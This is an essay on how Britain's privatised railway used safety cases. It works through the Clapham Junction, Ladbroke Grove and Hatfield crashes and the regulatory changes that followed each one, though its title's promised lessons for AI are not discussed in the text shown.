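# Safety cases on Britain's privatised railway, from Clapham Junction to Hatfield, and what they show for AI

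## Clapham Junction, privatisation and the 1994 safety case regulations

A safety case is a document in which an organisation shows how it will run an operation safely, normally so that an outsider can decide whether it should go ahead. A railway that owns its track, signals and trains can settle most safety questions by giving orders to its own staff. Britain gave up that arrangement in the 1990s, when it split British Rail, the state-owned national railway, into about a hundred organisations. From 1994, the law required the companies running track, trains and stations to hold safety cases that someone else had accepted.

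The background to those rules includes a crash six years earlier outside Clapham Junction station in south London, though the two are less closely connected than the dates suggest.

### The wire in the relay room

A signal of the kind at Clapham protects the stretch of track beyond it. A weak electric current runs through the rails there (a "track circuit") and holds closed a relay, an electrically operated switch. When a train arrives, its wheels short the circuit, the relay opens, and the signal behind the train turns red. The relay also opens if the power fails, so the signal turns red then too. The dangerous fault is current reaching the signal by an unintended route, which can stop it from turning red when a train is on the track ahead.

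Two track circuits, DL and DM, controlled signal WF138, which stood just under a mile from the room that housed its relays. Under the old wiring a single wire ran from the DM relay to a fuse. In December 1988 British Rail was partway through resignalling the lines into Waterloo, and the new wiring took the current from the DM relay through the DL relay and only then to the fuse, so that a train on either circuit would turn the signal red. Anthony Hidden's *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), the report of the public inquiry that Hidden, a barrister, led for the government, reconstructs what went wrong:

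1. On Sunday 27 November 1988 a senior technician, Brian Hemingway, connected the new wires. He should have disconnected the old wire at both ends, but he left it attached at the fuse. At the relay he took it off its terminal and pushed it aside, without cutting it short, taping the bare end or tying it back.
2. On Sunday 11 December Hemingway replaced the relay next door, a unit somewhat bigger than a car battery. The work disturbed the wiring, and the bare end of the old wire moved back against its former terminal.
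3. Current could now run straight from the DM relay to the fuse by the old route. This "false feed" bypassed the DL relay. A train on circuit DL still opened that relay, as it should, but the signal no longer depended on it.
4. On Monday morning the early trains ran far enough apart for the fault to do no harm. A few drivers noticed signals changing in an unusual order and assumed that the signalman had his reasons.
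5. Shortly after 8 a.m. the driver of a train from Basingstoke saw WF138 go to red, and he stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman. He trusted WF138 to be red behind him, and it was not. The driver of a crowded train from Poole passed it on a proceed indication, came round a curve and found the Basingstoke train standing in front of him.

The Poole train braked hard, ran into the back of the Basingstoke train, veered to the right and struck a third, empty train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died, all of them from the front two coaches of the Poole train, and nearly 500 were injured, 69 of them seriously.

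### Why nobody caught the mistake

Hemingway accepted almost all the blame, which Hidden thought was more than he deserved. Hemingway had left old wires long and loose for sixteen years. He had learned the job by watching other people, with a few short courses, and had become a senior technician without sitting an examination. Many of his colleagues worked in the same way. British Rail's barrister conceded at the hearing that British Rail was at fault for these habits.

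Forgetting the tape and the fuse end, however, was unusual for Hemingway. Hidden inferred that someone had interrupted him and that he came back believing he had finished. Hemingway could not remember the job at all, though he did remember people coming into the room that day.

Hidden also blamed the working week, again on the balance of probability. In the thirteen weeks before the crash, 28% of the workforce had worked seven days every week, and another 34% had taken one day off a fortnight. Staff signed up for weekend overtime by ticking a sheet on a noticeboard, and a man could double his basic pay by working it. Hemingway denied that tiredness had played any part. Hidden thought that months without a proper day off had dulled the men's attention, though he did not think they were exhausted, since the work was light and involved hours of waiting.

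Every installer slips occasionally, which is why signalling work needs a second pair of eyes. The check that mattered here was an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer counts the wires on each terminal and compares the number with the diagram. It would have shown two wires on the fuse where there should have been one. A departmental instruction called SL-53, issued in May 1987, required it. Nobody did it:

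- Hemingway's supervisor, Derek Bumstead, spent the day outside leading a gang on the track and never entered the relay room. He had not received SL-53.
- The testing engineer, Peter Dray, was filling a temporary post he did not want. He thought his job was to check that the signals worked, and that counting wires was for others.
- Gordon Callander, who had held the post until that October, had glanced at SL-53 and filed it. He nevertheless drafted the certificate on which testers signed that they had complied with it.
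- Geoffrey Bailey, until that May the engineer in charge of testing new work across the whole region, believed that SL-53 was not yet in force.

Hidden concluded that the result would have been the same if Callander or Bailey had been in charge of testing that Sunday, which makes it hard to attribute the Clapham accident to one man's lapse.

British Rail had also had a warning in November 1985, when a signal near Oxted in Surrey wrongly showed green after new signalling came into use, partly because two wires were attached to a terminal meant for one. The internal inquiry called for full wire counts. The region's head of signalling, Clifford Hale, asked for 64 places on testing courses for the following year, but the national training school refused because it lacked the resources. The region ran no testing course of its own in the three years before Clapham. Each year, inadequate testing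 there continued to cause about five "wrong-side failures", which are failures that leave the railway less safe. Managers could easily miss this because their computer system put every wrong-side failure into one category, from a dead bulb on a signalman's panel to a false green.

The Waterloo project had no single person in charge. British Rail first proposed it in 1978, and ministers approved it in December 1984. Callander, then in a fairly junior post, drew up the weekend timetable in 1986 on his own initiative and based it on that year's staff numbers. Skilled staff then left, but the timetable stayed the same. He asked for two extra three-month gaps but never got them. His plan also reversed an earlier decision to leave the new signals until the final changeover of each stage. That earlier approach would have meant less rewiring in the old relay room. Hidden thought Callander's plan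 was safe if staff carried it out properly, but he found no sign that Callander's superiors had noticed the change.

From the day the report came out, people disagreed about whether a lack of money was behind all this. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, shows that the opposition's John Prescott blamed a 51% cut in government grants over five years. The transport secretary, Cecil Parkinson, replied that British Rail had told the inquiry that lack of funds never constrained its spending on safety. British Rail did tell Hidden this, but he was not much reassured, and pointed to the six years the Waterloo scheme had waited for approval.

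### Ninety-three recommendations, and no safety case

Hidden made 93 recommendations, the figure Parkinson gave the Commons, though accounts of the report differ on the number. The printed list ends at number 93 but skips 29 and 30, which a correction slip supplies. These two call for one named person to be in overall charge of each new works scheme, with a project manager under that person.

Hidden did not ask for a safety case in any of his 93 recommendations. He wanted independent wire counts, limits on overtime, trained and certified testers, and automatic train protection (equipment that stops a train if its driver does not) within five years of British Rail choosing a system. About twenty of the recommendations concern the emergency services and hospitals. His closest proposals to a safety case were independent audits of all safety-related work and a clearer law on which new works needed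 government approval.

The existing law on approval had more or less stopped working. British Rail was supposed to submit certain new works to the Railway Inspectorate before using them, but it notified the inspectors of only two parts of the Waterloo scheme, and they inspected both after the equipment had come into service. The inspectors could not force British Rail to submit the rest.

In August 2017 a passenger train leaving Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train, after people working on the signalling had added temporary wiring without following the proper controls. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch feared that the industry was forgetting the lessons about wiring it had learned from Clapham.

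### What privatisation added

The demand for safety cases came from the plan to break up British Rail. In July 1992, the minister Roger Freeman told Parliament that the government was asking the Health and Safety Commission to study what privatisation would mean for safety and to make detailed recommendations (Hansard, 1992). The Commission oversaw the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which by then included the Railway Inspectorate. The Independent reported that the Commission's chairman, Sir John Cullen, had publicly warned that, without tight controls, accidents could become more frequent and more severe, and that companies with little or no experience of railways might enter the industry.

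The Commission's January 1993 report recommended safety cases because privatisation would divide control of operations. British Rail's managers had been able to change the track, the timetable and the drivers' rules together, though they managed this badly at Clapham. After the break-up, no company would have that power. Unless the law assigned responsibility, nobody in particular would be responsible for the risks where one company's work met another's (interface risks).

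A 1991 European Community directive pushed in a similar direction, though less hard. It opened national tracks to some outside operators and required member states only to separate the accounts for track from those for trains. Separate organisations were optional, and Britain chose to create them. Guy Hoedts of SNCF, the French state railway, outlined the directive to a seminar in Angers in October 1993, and his notes are in the International Railway Safety Council's *Index of 1993 Conference Papers* (1993). The same index lists a paper on risk management and "safety case practice" by David Rayner and David Maidment, two British Rail managers who had given evidence to Hidden. British Rail was therefore working with safety cases before any railway regulation required them.

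Other British industries used safety cases before the railway did. The best-known example is offshore oil, which adopted them after the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 people died in July 1988. In November 1990 the inquiry's chairman, the judge Lord Cullen (not the Sir John Cullen of the Commission), recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator. Hidden had reported a year earlier, which may be why his list contains nothing similar. Any influence Piper Alpha had on the railway rules was probably indirect, in that it helped to make safety cases familiar in British regulation shortly before the government needed them for trains. Clapham's influence is harder to establish. The accident discredited the idea that a railway could rely on good intentions and unread instructions, but it happened on a unified railway, so new boundaries between companies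 played no part in it.

### Who accepted what

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February 1994, a few weeks before Railtrack took over the national track and signalling. According to their preamble, they gave effect to the Commission's proposals "without modifications". In February 1996 another minister, John Watts, told Parliament that the government had implemented the Commission's recommendations in full (Hansard, 1996). Companies already running trains, track or stations had two years to complete the process.

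The Regulations defined a safety case as a document containing the particulars they listed, so anything else a company included was not legally part of it. The HSE accepted the safety case of the infrastructure controller, the company in operational control of the track and signalling, which on the main network was Railtrack. The controller could accept the safety cases of companies that wanted to run trains on its track only after the HSE had accepted its own.

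| Operation | Who accepted the safety case | What the accepting body had to be satisfied about |
|---|---|---|
| Track and signalling | The HSE | The case for health and safety made out in the document |
| Trains on another company's track | The infrastructure controller | That the procedures affecting its own safety duties would allow it to meet those duties |
| Stations | The controller, if it owned the station and controlled all the track serving it; otherwise the HSE, after considering the controller's views | The same test as above, depending on who accepted |

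The HSE had to be satisfied with the case for safety in the document, but under regulation 2(4) the controller looked only at the train operator's procedures that affected, or were likely to affect, the controller's own legal duties. It then asked whether those procedures, together with those in every other safety case it had written or accepted, would be "capable of ensuring compliance by that controller with those duties".

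This test made sense because Railtrack was the one company with a view of the whole network, and it had to consider each newcomer alongside everyone already there, which is where interface risks arise. But some risks could fall outside the test. How a train company protected its own on-board staff from injury, for example, might never bear on Railtrack's duties. The HSE received a copy of each accepted case but did not have to approve it, so nobody had to be satisfied with a train operator's safety case as a whole. The narrow test also limited what went into the document, because the Regulations required no more detail than the accepting body needed to apply its test, except on crowding and evacuation at stations.

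### A new train operator goes through the process

Suppose that a new company wants to run passenger trains into Waterloo in 1996, after Railtrack's own safety case has gone through.

The company first writes its case, consulting its employees' safety representatives. It describes the service, the equipment, and the operating and maintenance procedures that affect safety. It sets out the main findings of its risk assessment and tries to show that its management system is adequate, that its staff are competent, and that safety information will reach the other operators who need it. It explains how it will supervise contractors, deal with emergencies, and investigate accidents jointly with other companies. It must also arrange audits by people who are independent enough of the management system to judge it objectively, though they may be the company's own employees.

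The company sends the case to Railtrack and agrees in writing to comply with any reasonable request it makes on matters that affect Railtrack's safety duties. Railtrack tells the HSE that the case has arrived. Railtrack then examines the case against criteria that it had to publish in its own safety case, and records what it checked and found. If Railtrack is satisfied, it notifies the company, identifies the procedures that affect its own duties, and copies everything to the HSE. The company then waits 28 days before running its first train.

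If Railtrack refuses, it must give reasons, and the company has 28 days to appeal to the Secretary of State for Transport. Railtrack cannot block a newcomer by delaying, because failing to decide within a reasonable time counts as a refusal. The Secretary of State considers any advice from the Health and Safety Commission and applies the same narrow test that Railtrack should have applied, so an appeal does not examine more broadly whether the company is safe.

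Once trains are running, the company must keep the document up to date. A change that makes the case materially different goes back to Railtrack, which either accepts it or replies that its own duties are unaffected, and the company waits another 28 days before making the change. At least every three years it must review the whole case thoroughly and send Railtrack a report of the review. Other railway operators whose work affects the company's, or is affected by it, have to co-operate with it so that it can comply, and so do contractors working on its premises or equipment, even though maintenance contractors needed no safety case of their own. Railtrack had to have arrangements for checking that operators followed their accepted procedures, again only as far as its own duties were concerned. (It lost the job of accepting other companies' cases after the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999.)

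Regulation 7 is the most relevant to Clapham. It obliged a company to follow the procedures in its accepted safety case and made failure to do so a criminal offence. The company had two defences. It could prove that following the procedure would have been worse for safety in the circumstances and that there was no time to revise the case, or that another party's failure to co-operate had caused the breach despite the company's best efforts. Neither would have helped British Rail in November 1988. If its signalling department had been working under an accepted safety case that included SL-53, an instruction that hardly anyone had read, the failure to carry out a wire count would have broken the law as well as the instruction.

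Even under the safety case regulations, an auditor would have had to watch the work in a relay room on a Sunday to discover that nobody was counting the wires. There was a written instruction to count them, and there were certificates stating that testers had complied with it. Hidden remarked that an outsider who read the department's instructions in the month before the crash might well have thought that all was well. An inspector deciding whether to accept a safety case reads much the same kind of document.

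## Ladbroke Grove: what accepted safety cases missed

Shortly after 8 a.m. on 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter service a few minutes out of Paddington passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a First Great Western express almost head-on. The trains' combined speed was about 130 mph, and spilt diesel caught fire. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers, and more than 400 were injured.

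Railtrack and both train companies held accepted safety cases. The government gave the inquiry to Lord Cullen, the judge who had recommended safety cases for offshore oil after Piper Alpha, so he was now examining a kind of regime he had done much to win acceptance for. Part 1 of his report, *The Ladbroke Grove Rail Inquiry*, was published in June 2001 and covered the crash. Part 2, published on 20 September, covered safety management and regulation. Thompsons Solicitors' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0* points out that Cullen could consider how privatisation had affected safety but had no remit to say who should own the railway.

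### Eight earlier warnings at one signal

The driver of the Thames train, Michael Hodder, had qualified thirteen days earlier. The signal before SN109 showed him a single yellow, which means the next one may be red. A warning horn sounded in his cab and he cancelled it, as drivers did many times a day, since the same horn sounded for yellow and red signals. He then accelerated. SN109 was at red to let the express through, and the points beyond it led onto the express's line.

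Hodder died in the crash, so Cullen had to infer what he had seen. Signal SN109 stood on a gantry above several parallel tracks. A bridge and the overhead electric wires hid it from drivers until late in their approach, and its lamps had an unusual layout. The low sun behind the train was shining onto the signals. Cullen concluded that Hodder had probably believed he had permission to proceed.

Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times since August 1993, an error the industry calls a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. Hodder's was the ninth. The eight earlier SPADs, by different drivers, suggest that the signal was hard to read.

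Under Railway Group Standards, the common technical rules for companies sharing the network, Railtrack was supposed to respond to this by convening a signal sighting committee, a small group that goes out to the track and judges whether drivers can see the signal in time. Railtrack did not convene the committees that SN109's record required. Cullen put this down partly to incompetent management. He also found that nobody higher up had any way of knowing whether the people responsible for calling these committees were doing so.

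Railtrack also failed to act properly on the recommendations of the formal inquiries into a collision at Royal Oak, just outside Paddington, in November 1995 and a serious SPAD at SN109 itself in February 1998. It set up several groups to look at SPADs around Paddington, but they achieved little. In August 1998 Alison Forster, First Great Western's operations and safety director, wrote to ask, as a matter of urgency, what Railtrack intended to do about SN109, but she never got a satisfactory answer.

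Forster's letter shows a weakness in the 1994 arrangement. Railtrack could refuse a train operator's safety case, but an operator could not refuse Railtrack's. First Great Western had correctly identified a signal that endangered its passengers, but in practice it could only keep writing letters or complain to the regulator.

Thames Trains had not told Hodder about SN109's history, although its safety case had to cover both staff competence and the sharing of safety information. Hodder's instructor thought his own job was to teach him to drive the train, and that teaching him the route was someone else's. Cullen found serious failings in the company's driver training and in how its managers communicated with each other.

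The Railway Inspectorate was meant to check the track layout independently. British Rail had designed the new signalling out of Paddington before privatisation, and trains had been using it for years, but the Inspectorate had still not approved it. Cullen blamed a shortage of inspectors and a lack of vigour in pursuing problems, and he thought the Inspectorate had trusted the companies too much. The inspectors had more of an excuse at Clapham, where British Rail had not sent them most of the scheme.

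The last barrier was the signalling centre at Slough, where an alarm showed that the train had passed the signal. The signallers had only seconds to act. They were used to waiting to see whether a driver would stop just past a red signal, since most did. Cullen thought the regime at Slough was slack and complacent.

### The equipment that would have stopped the train

Automatic train protection would have prevented the crash, whatever Hodder believed he had seen. Hidden had asked for it after Clapham, and British Rail had tried it on two routes, including the Great Western main line out of Paddington. Thames Trains ran on that line without it, having commissioned a cost-benefit analysis that came out against fitting it.

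The law behind such an analysis requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may reject a further measure only if it would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth, so a measure that costs slightly more is still required. To apply this test, an analyst estimates how many deaths the equipment would prevent over its life, multiplies that number by the money value placed on preventing one death, and compares the result with the equipment's price. British Rail had estimated that fitting automatic train protection nationally would cost more than £10 million for each death prevented, several times what the industry normally spent.

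A cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), was also on the way. It applies the brakes if a train passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast. It cannot reliably stop the fastest trains in time, but it would probably have stopped Hodder's, which was travelling at about 40 mph. Regulations made two months before the crash required the industry to fit TPWS by the end of 2003. That weakened the case for the expensive system, which would have had only a few years to prevent accidents that TPWS would not. Cullen found Thames Trains' decision reasonable.

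That conclusion is uncomfortable, but it seems right on the figures the company had. The analysis depends on its estimate of how often trains will pass red signals in dangerous places, and an average for the network would understate the danger on a route with a signal like SN109. The cost-benefit argument did not excuse Railtrack, because sending a few people to look at a signal costs next to nothing. A company can be right to reject the £10 million measure and still be far from ALARP because it has neglected cheap ones.

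### Descriptions without an argument

In Part 2 of his report, Cullen examined the safety cases. To show in writing that its risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a company would have had to list its main risks, say what further measures it had considered for each, and explain why it had rejected any of them. Railtrack did not have to ask for this, because it had to consider only its own legal duties when it accepted a case. Companies tend to write their safety cases to meet the checks they expect.

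A safety case written for such a narrow test can describe a company's arrangements accurately without showing that they are sufficient. For example, "New drivers complete a course and are then assessed" only describes driver training. An argument that the training is sufficient would have to set out what a new driver needs to know about the signals out of Paddington, how the course teaches it, and what evidence there is that drivers who pass have learned it. The description could be accurate even if nobody was teaching Hodder about SN109, but anyone who tried to write the argument at Thames Trains in 1999 would have had to find out who was teaching him about it.

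Audits should have caught some of this, but the auditors mostly checked whether a company had the procedures and records that its safety case promised, and spent too little effort on what its staff were doing. Such an audit would have passed Railtrack's arrangements for signal sighting committees, because the rule existed. To find the failure, an auditor had to pick a signal from a list of those that drivers had repeatedly passed at red, and ask to see the committee's report on it.

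Enforcement was weak too. The 1994 Regulations had made it a crime to depart from the procedures in an accepted safety case, but the large fines for Ladbroke Grove came years later under the general health and safety law of 1974, which did not depend on safety cases. Thames Trains paid £2 million in 2004, and Network Rail, which had taken over Railtrack's business and liabilities, paid £4 million in 2007.

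### Why not just write rules?

One could conclude from this that the railway should drop safety cases and go back to detailed rules. A rule is quicker to check than an argument, it applies equally to a company with a poor safety department, and a company cannot meet it just by writing well. TPWS is the best evidence for this view. The law required the industry to fit it by a set date, and operators did not have to argue in their safety cases about whether it was worthwhile. The industry fitted it, and by its own estimates the risk from SPADs fell by around nine-tenths over the next decade. Other measures, including better driver training and work on the worst signals, account for some of that fall, but TPWS was the largest single change.

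But Ladbroke Grove was also a failure of rules. The requirement to convene a signal sighting committee was a clear rule, and Railtrack did not follow it for six years. Prescriptive rules work well for a known hazard with a known remedy, particularly when the remedy is equipment that an inspector can see on the track. They work less well for a hazard that comes from how one company's training, another's signals and a third's timetable combine at one junction, since nobody writing national rules knows about that junction.

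Cullen kept the safety case regime. He accepted that it had brought real benefits, chiefly by making companies think through their hazards and who was responsible for controlling them, which many had never done systematically. The railway had never relied on safety cases alone, as it also had the Group Standards, which contained many prescriptive rules. He criticised how companies wrote the cases and how others checked them. His position is reasonable, but the benefits are hard to measure, because nobody could count the accidents prevented by what managers noticed while writing a safety case.

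### Taking acceptance away from Railtrack

Railtrack lost its power to accept train operators' safety cases soon after the crash. The argument for giving it that power had been that it could see the whole network, but the operators were also its customers and paid to use its track. If Railtrack refused a safety case, it lost income. If it demanded costly changes, the operator could suspect it of shifting its own expenses onto others, so even a fair decision would look doubtful to someone. Railtrack also had its own failings at the boundary between track and trains, which made it badly placed to judge how well its customers managed that boundary.

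This was a poor design even if Railtrack never accepted a bad safety case for money. The narrow legal test was at least as serious a defect.

The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 dealt with both problems. From the end of that year the HSE accepted the safety cases of train and station operators as well as Railtrack's. At about the same time Railtrack's Safety and Standards Directorate, which wrote the Group Standards, became a separate company called Railway Safety. But the new company was still a subsidiary of Railtrack's parent group. Railtrack, as infrastructure controller, also still took part in reviewing an operator's case before the HSE decided. Cullen called the new Regulations a half-way house.

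Moving acceptance of safety cases to the HSE removed the commercial conflict, but it gave more work to the organisation whose inspectors had not managed to approve the signalling at Paddington. The change could only work if the HSE also became less trusting and got enough extra staff to give inspectors time to read the safety cases.

Cullen wanted the separation to go further. In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, a non-profit company owned by the whole industry, replaced Railway Safety. Maxwell, who joined Railtrack's standards department soon after the crash, recalls in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years* that he was revising telecoms standards when, with Part 1 about to appear, his managers moved him to the standard on signal sighting. Part 1 contained ten recommendations in that area.

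The Rail Accident Investigation Branch followed in 2005. Until then the Railway Inspectorate had both regulated the railway and investigated its accidents, so after a crash like Ladbroke Grove it would have to ask why it had not approved the signalling. A separate branch can question the regulator as freely as it questions a train company, and it does not assign blame. Turner (2024), in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years*, describes the result as a three-way approach, in which different bodies set standards, investigate accidents and regulate. Thompsons Solicitors note that Railtrack went into administration two weeks after Cullen published Part 2, so it never took part in this arrangement.

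The main-line safety case ended in 2006, when new regulations putting a European directive into British law replaced it with a safety certificate for companies running trains and a safety authorisation for the company managing the track. The Office of Rail Regulation, which took over the HSE's railway work that April, issued both. To get one, a company must show that it has an adequate safety management system, which includes its arrangements for assessing risks, training staff and checking its own work. It must renew the certificate at least every five years and has a legal duty to co-operate with the other companies on the network.

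The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable remained, because it came from the 1974 Act and had never depended on safety cases. What a company must prove on paper before it may run trains did change. To get a certificate, a company mainly has to describe its arrangements, and more of the judgement about whether they are enough falls to inspectors who visit once the trains are running.

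## Hatfield: contractors, shared risks and the Yellow Book

On 17 October 2000, while Cullen was still working on his inquiry, the 12.10 from King's Cross to Leeds derailed south of Hatfield. It was travelling at 115 mph, the permitted speed, round a gentle curve at Welham Green when the outer rail shattered. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track. The buffet car hit two of the structures that hold up the overhead wires, and four people in it died. More than 70 others were injured.

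The rail at Hatfield had been in bad condition for a long time, and the companies responsible for it knew that. Nobody on the train or in the signal box had made a mistake.

### How a rail cracks

A train's wheel touches the rail over a patch about the size of a small coin, pressing down on it and dragging along and across it. If the forces are high enough, each wheel slightly distorts the surface of the steel, and after many thousands of wheels the surface begins to crack. Engineers call this rolling contact fatigue. At Hatfield the cracks were on the "gauge corner", the inner top edge of the rail, where wheels press on a curve.

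Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* explains why these cracks are hard to judge. Rail makers cool the steel quickly, so the outside hardens while the core is still hot. As the core cools, it shrinks, which compresses the outer layer and leaves the core under tension. A crack grows slowly through the compressed outer layer, but when it reaches the core it turns and runs quickly through the rail. A rail can therefore carry surface cracks for months and then break with little further warning. At Welham Green, about 35 metres of rail broke into more than 300 pieces.

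Inspectors in 2000 could not reliably tell which cracks had turned downwards. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) called for research on predicting the turn, and for equipment that could find cracks at a wider range of angles. Without these, the safe course was to replace a badly cracked rail soon and slow the trains in the meantime.

### What Railtrack and Balfour Beatty knew

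Balfour Beatty Rail Maintenance inspected and maintained this track under contract to Railtrack. Accounts differ on when the two companies learned of the cracks. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* says they were discovered eleven months before the crash. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*, the rail industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known for two years. WSWS (2001), a socialist news site describing a leaked draft of that inquiry, adds that quarterly ultrasonic tests had shown serious fatigue and that someone had proposed replacing the rail within six months. A December 1999 letter, which the official investigators later saw, also warned more generally that Railtrack's specification for the line was not enough to guard against this kind of fatigue.

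The rail was still there the following October. The Evatt Foundation, an Australian research institute, says that it was due to be replaced a month later, and that this would probably have happened much sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had agreed on a time during the busy summer. But *Remembering Hatfield*, from the Rail Safety and Standards Board, says the replacement was planned for months after the crash.

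Replacing a rail means closing the line, so a delay in doing it is understandable. It is much harder to understand why trains kept crossing this rail at 115 mph. A temporary speed restriction needs little more than signs and a notice to drivers. But it delays every train on the line, and Railtrack had to compensate train operators for delays it caused. Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, later told MPs that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".

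The Investigation Board, which oversaw the official investigation, gave the direct cause as a train running at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as poor, which Railtrack or its contractor should have replaced or protected with a speed restriction. Because prosecutions were possible, the Board did not say in 2002 who had failed to act, but its recommendations suggest what it had found. It wanted Railtrack to specify who was responsible for imposing speed restrictions, allow enough time on the track for maintenance, and check its contracts for "perverse incentives". Railtrack had by then held an accepted safety case for years, but the Board still wanted it to start installing systems that would provide basic information such as the number of defects in its track.

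Railtrack acted quickly after the crash killed four people. Two days later it imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on main lines, Railway Gazette reported, and over two years of rail replacement followed.

### The official report and the trial

The Office of Rail Regulation published the final report in July 2006. Kemp quotes its main findings, that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty effectively. Railtrack had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors, and some of the people it employed to check the contractors' work could not understand that work. One manager said discussions of track work were too technical for him to keep up with. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I do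 not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

The trade magazine Building picked out another of the report's recommendations, that the industry should pay more attention to risk when it decides *not* to do something. Leaving a cracked rail in place for another month is such a decision, even if nobody records it as one.

In 2003 prosecutors charged five managers and two companies, Balfour Beatty and Network Rail (as Railtrack's successor), with manslaughter and health and safety offences. The manslaughter charges failed. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to the health and safety charges during the trial in 2005, and the jury convicted Network Rail of breaching health and safety law that September. The court fined Network Rail £3.5 million and Balfour Beatty £10 million. The Court of Appeal cut Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million in 2006.

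### Should the contractor have had a safety case?

Balfour Beatty needed a statutory safety case only for running rail vehicles, such as those used for track maintenance. For the rest of its work, its contract required it to give Railtrack an "assurance case", a document describing how it would do the job safely. Railtrack judged this document, which did not need the HSE's acceptance. A contractor that departed from its assurance case broke its contract, whereas a company that departed from a statutory safety case committed a crime.

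The HSE therefore saw track maintenance mainly through Railtrack's safety case, which had to explain how Railtrack supervised its contractors. This can work if the supervising company understands the job.

Cullen had to decide whether the law should require safety cases from contractors too. The argument for this was that contractors did some of the most dangerous and important work on the railway. A statutory safety case would have let the regulator question them directly and made their promises legally binding. It would also have treated a firm that maintained hundreds of miles of main line at least as seriously as a company that ran a few trains a day.

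Against this, Railtrack was supposed to remain responsible for its track even when contractors maintained it. If the HSE had accepted a contractor's safety case, Railtrack might have treated the acceptance as a substitute for its own checks. The requirement would also have been hard to limit, since contractors hired subcontractors, who hired labour agencies. A small firm would probably have bought a standard document from a consultant, and the HSE would have had to read it.

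Cullen preferred accreditation. An independent scheme would check whether a firm was competent to do a given type of safety-critical work, and the company that hired the firm would still have to manage each job. The main attraction of this approach was that it kept responsibility with the hiring company, and it also avoided a great deal of paperwork. The industry later set up a supplier approval scheme along these lines.

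Neither arrangement would probably have prevented the rail at Welham Green from breaking. The transport minister David Jamieson told Parliament that, as he understood it, Balfour Beatty had the safety and quality management systems that the railway's standards required at the time of the crash (Hansard, 2003). A firm with those systems would probably have won accreditation, and could probably have written an acceptable safety case. The Investigation Board proposed that Railtrack judge contractors more by watching them work and examining the track afterwards. Network Rail went further and decided in 2003 to take all routine maintenance back from its contractors, so that the people who found a bad rail would work for the same company as those who could slow the trains.

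### Joint safety cases

Two companies can share a risk, and greasing rails is a small example. Grease on the flange, the lip that keeps a wheel on the track, reduces wear on curves. Without enough grease, the flange and rail grind against each other, and in the worst case the wheel climbs off the rail. Excess grease spreads to the top of the rail, where it lengthens braking distances and can cause a train to pass a red signal. The greasing equipment may be on the track or the train. According to Kemp, privatisation left it unclear who had to keep the wheels greased, and after Hatfield a large proportion of the lubricators turned out not to work.

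One proposal put to Cullen was for companies to write joint safety cases for such interfaces. They would then have had to analyse the shared risk together, instead of each describing its own half and assuming the other half was in order. At Paddington, for example, Railtrack and the operators would have had to cover both the signals and the drivers' training in one argument.

Cullen rejected joint safety cases. With two or more authors, it would have been unclear which company had to keep the case up to date and which had broken the law if nobody followed it. Railtrack shared interfaces with every operator on the network, so there would also have been a great many joint cases, and each change to one would have needed several companies' consent. He preferred written agreements between the companies, which each company would index in its own safety case. An assessor could then look up the agreement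 on greasing in both companies' cases and see whether both thought the same company was doing it.

This does not fully solve the problem, because companies can only write an agreement about a risk they have noticed. Joint safety cases would have had the same limitation, which mattered a good deal for rail cracking.

### Did anyone answer for the whole?

Kemp, a railway engineer at Lancaster University, thinks that the official investigators concentrated too much on maintenance. Their 250-page report said almost nothing about why ordinary trains were cracking the rails in the first place. His own explanation is that the cracking "emerged" from many separate decisions, which people had made for other reasons:

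- Designers gave newer coaches stiffer suspension so that they would run steadily at high speed. The coaches in the Hatfield train resisted the turning of their axles more than twice as strongly as the previous generation had. Stiffly held axles cannot line up with a curve, so the wheels drag harder on the rail.
- British Rail specified one locomotive per train, partly to save money. It could pull more than twice as hard as each of the two power cars on the older expresses, and it put all that force through four axles.
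- Lower floors made trains easier for wheelchair users to board, but called for smaller wheels, which concentrate the load on a smaller patch of rail.
- Track managers wanted to save on new rails by swapping the left and right ones when the inner edges wore down. The unworn edges fitted the wheels badly, and trains needed heavier damping to cope.

None of these changes was large enough to make anyone reconsider the safety of the whole system. After privatisation, leasing companies owned the trains, operators ran them, Railtrack owned the track and contractors maintained it. Kemp says that for many purposes these responsibilities came together only in the Department for Transport, which could not settle questions about train suspension. Strict commercial contracts also made it harder for engineers from the different companies to meet and agree on the least bad compromise. After Hatfield, the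 industry created a Wheel-Rail Interface System Authority to work out compromises of this kind, but it did not last long.

British Rail's record weakens his argument, as he partly admits, because it owned both the track and the trains and still did not deal with the risk. It ordered the train that crashed, and its research centre had studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s. Yet its specifications for new trains never mentioned the problem, and Kemp says it had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well.

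Kemp also discloses that he was engineering director of the company that designed and built the locomotive. An explanation that puts much of the blame on the government's reorganisation of the industry is therefore convenient for him, though he does list the locomotive's own features among the causes.

His account explains persuasively why rails in the late 1990s needed more inspection, grinding and replacement than Railtrack had budgeted for, but it is less useful for explaining the crash itself. By October 2000 the risk at Welham Green came from a particular rail that Railtrack controlled and knew to be cracked, and Railtrack did not need a leasing company's consent to slow the trains.

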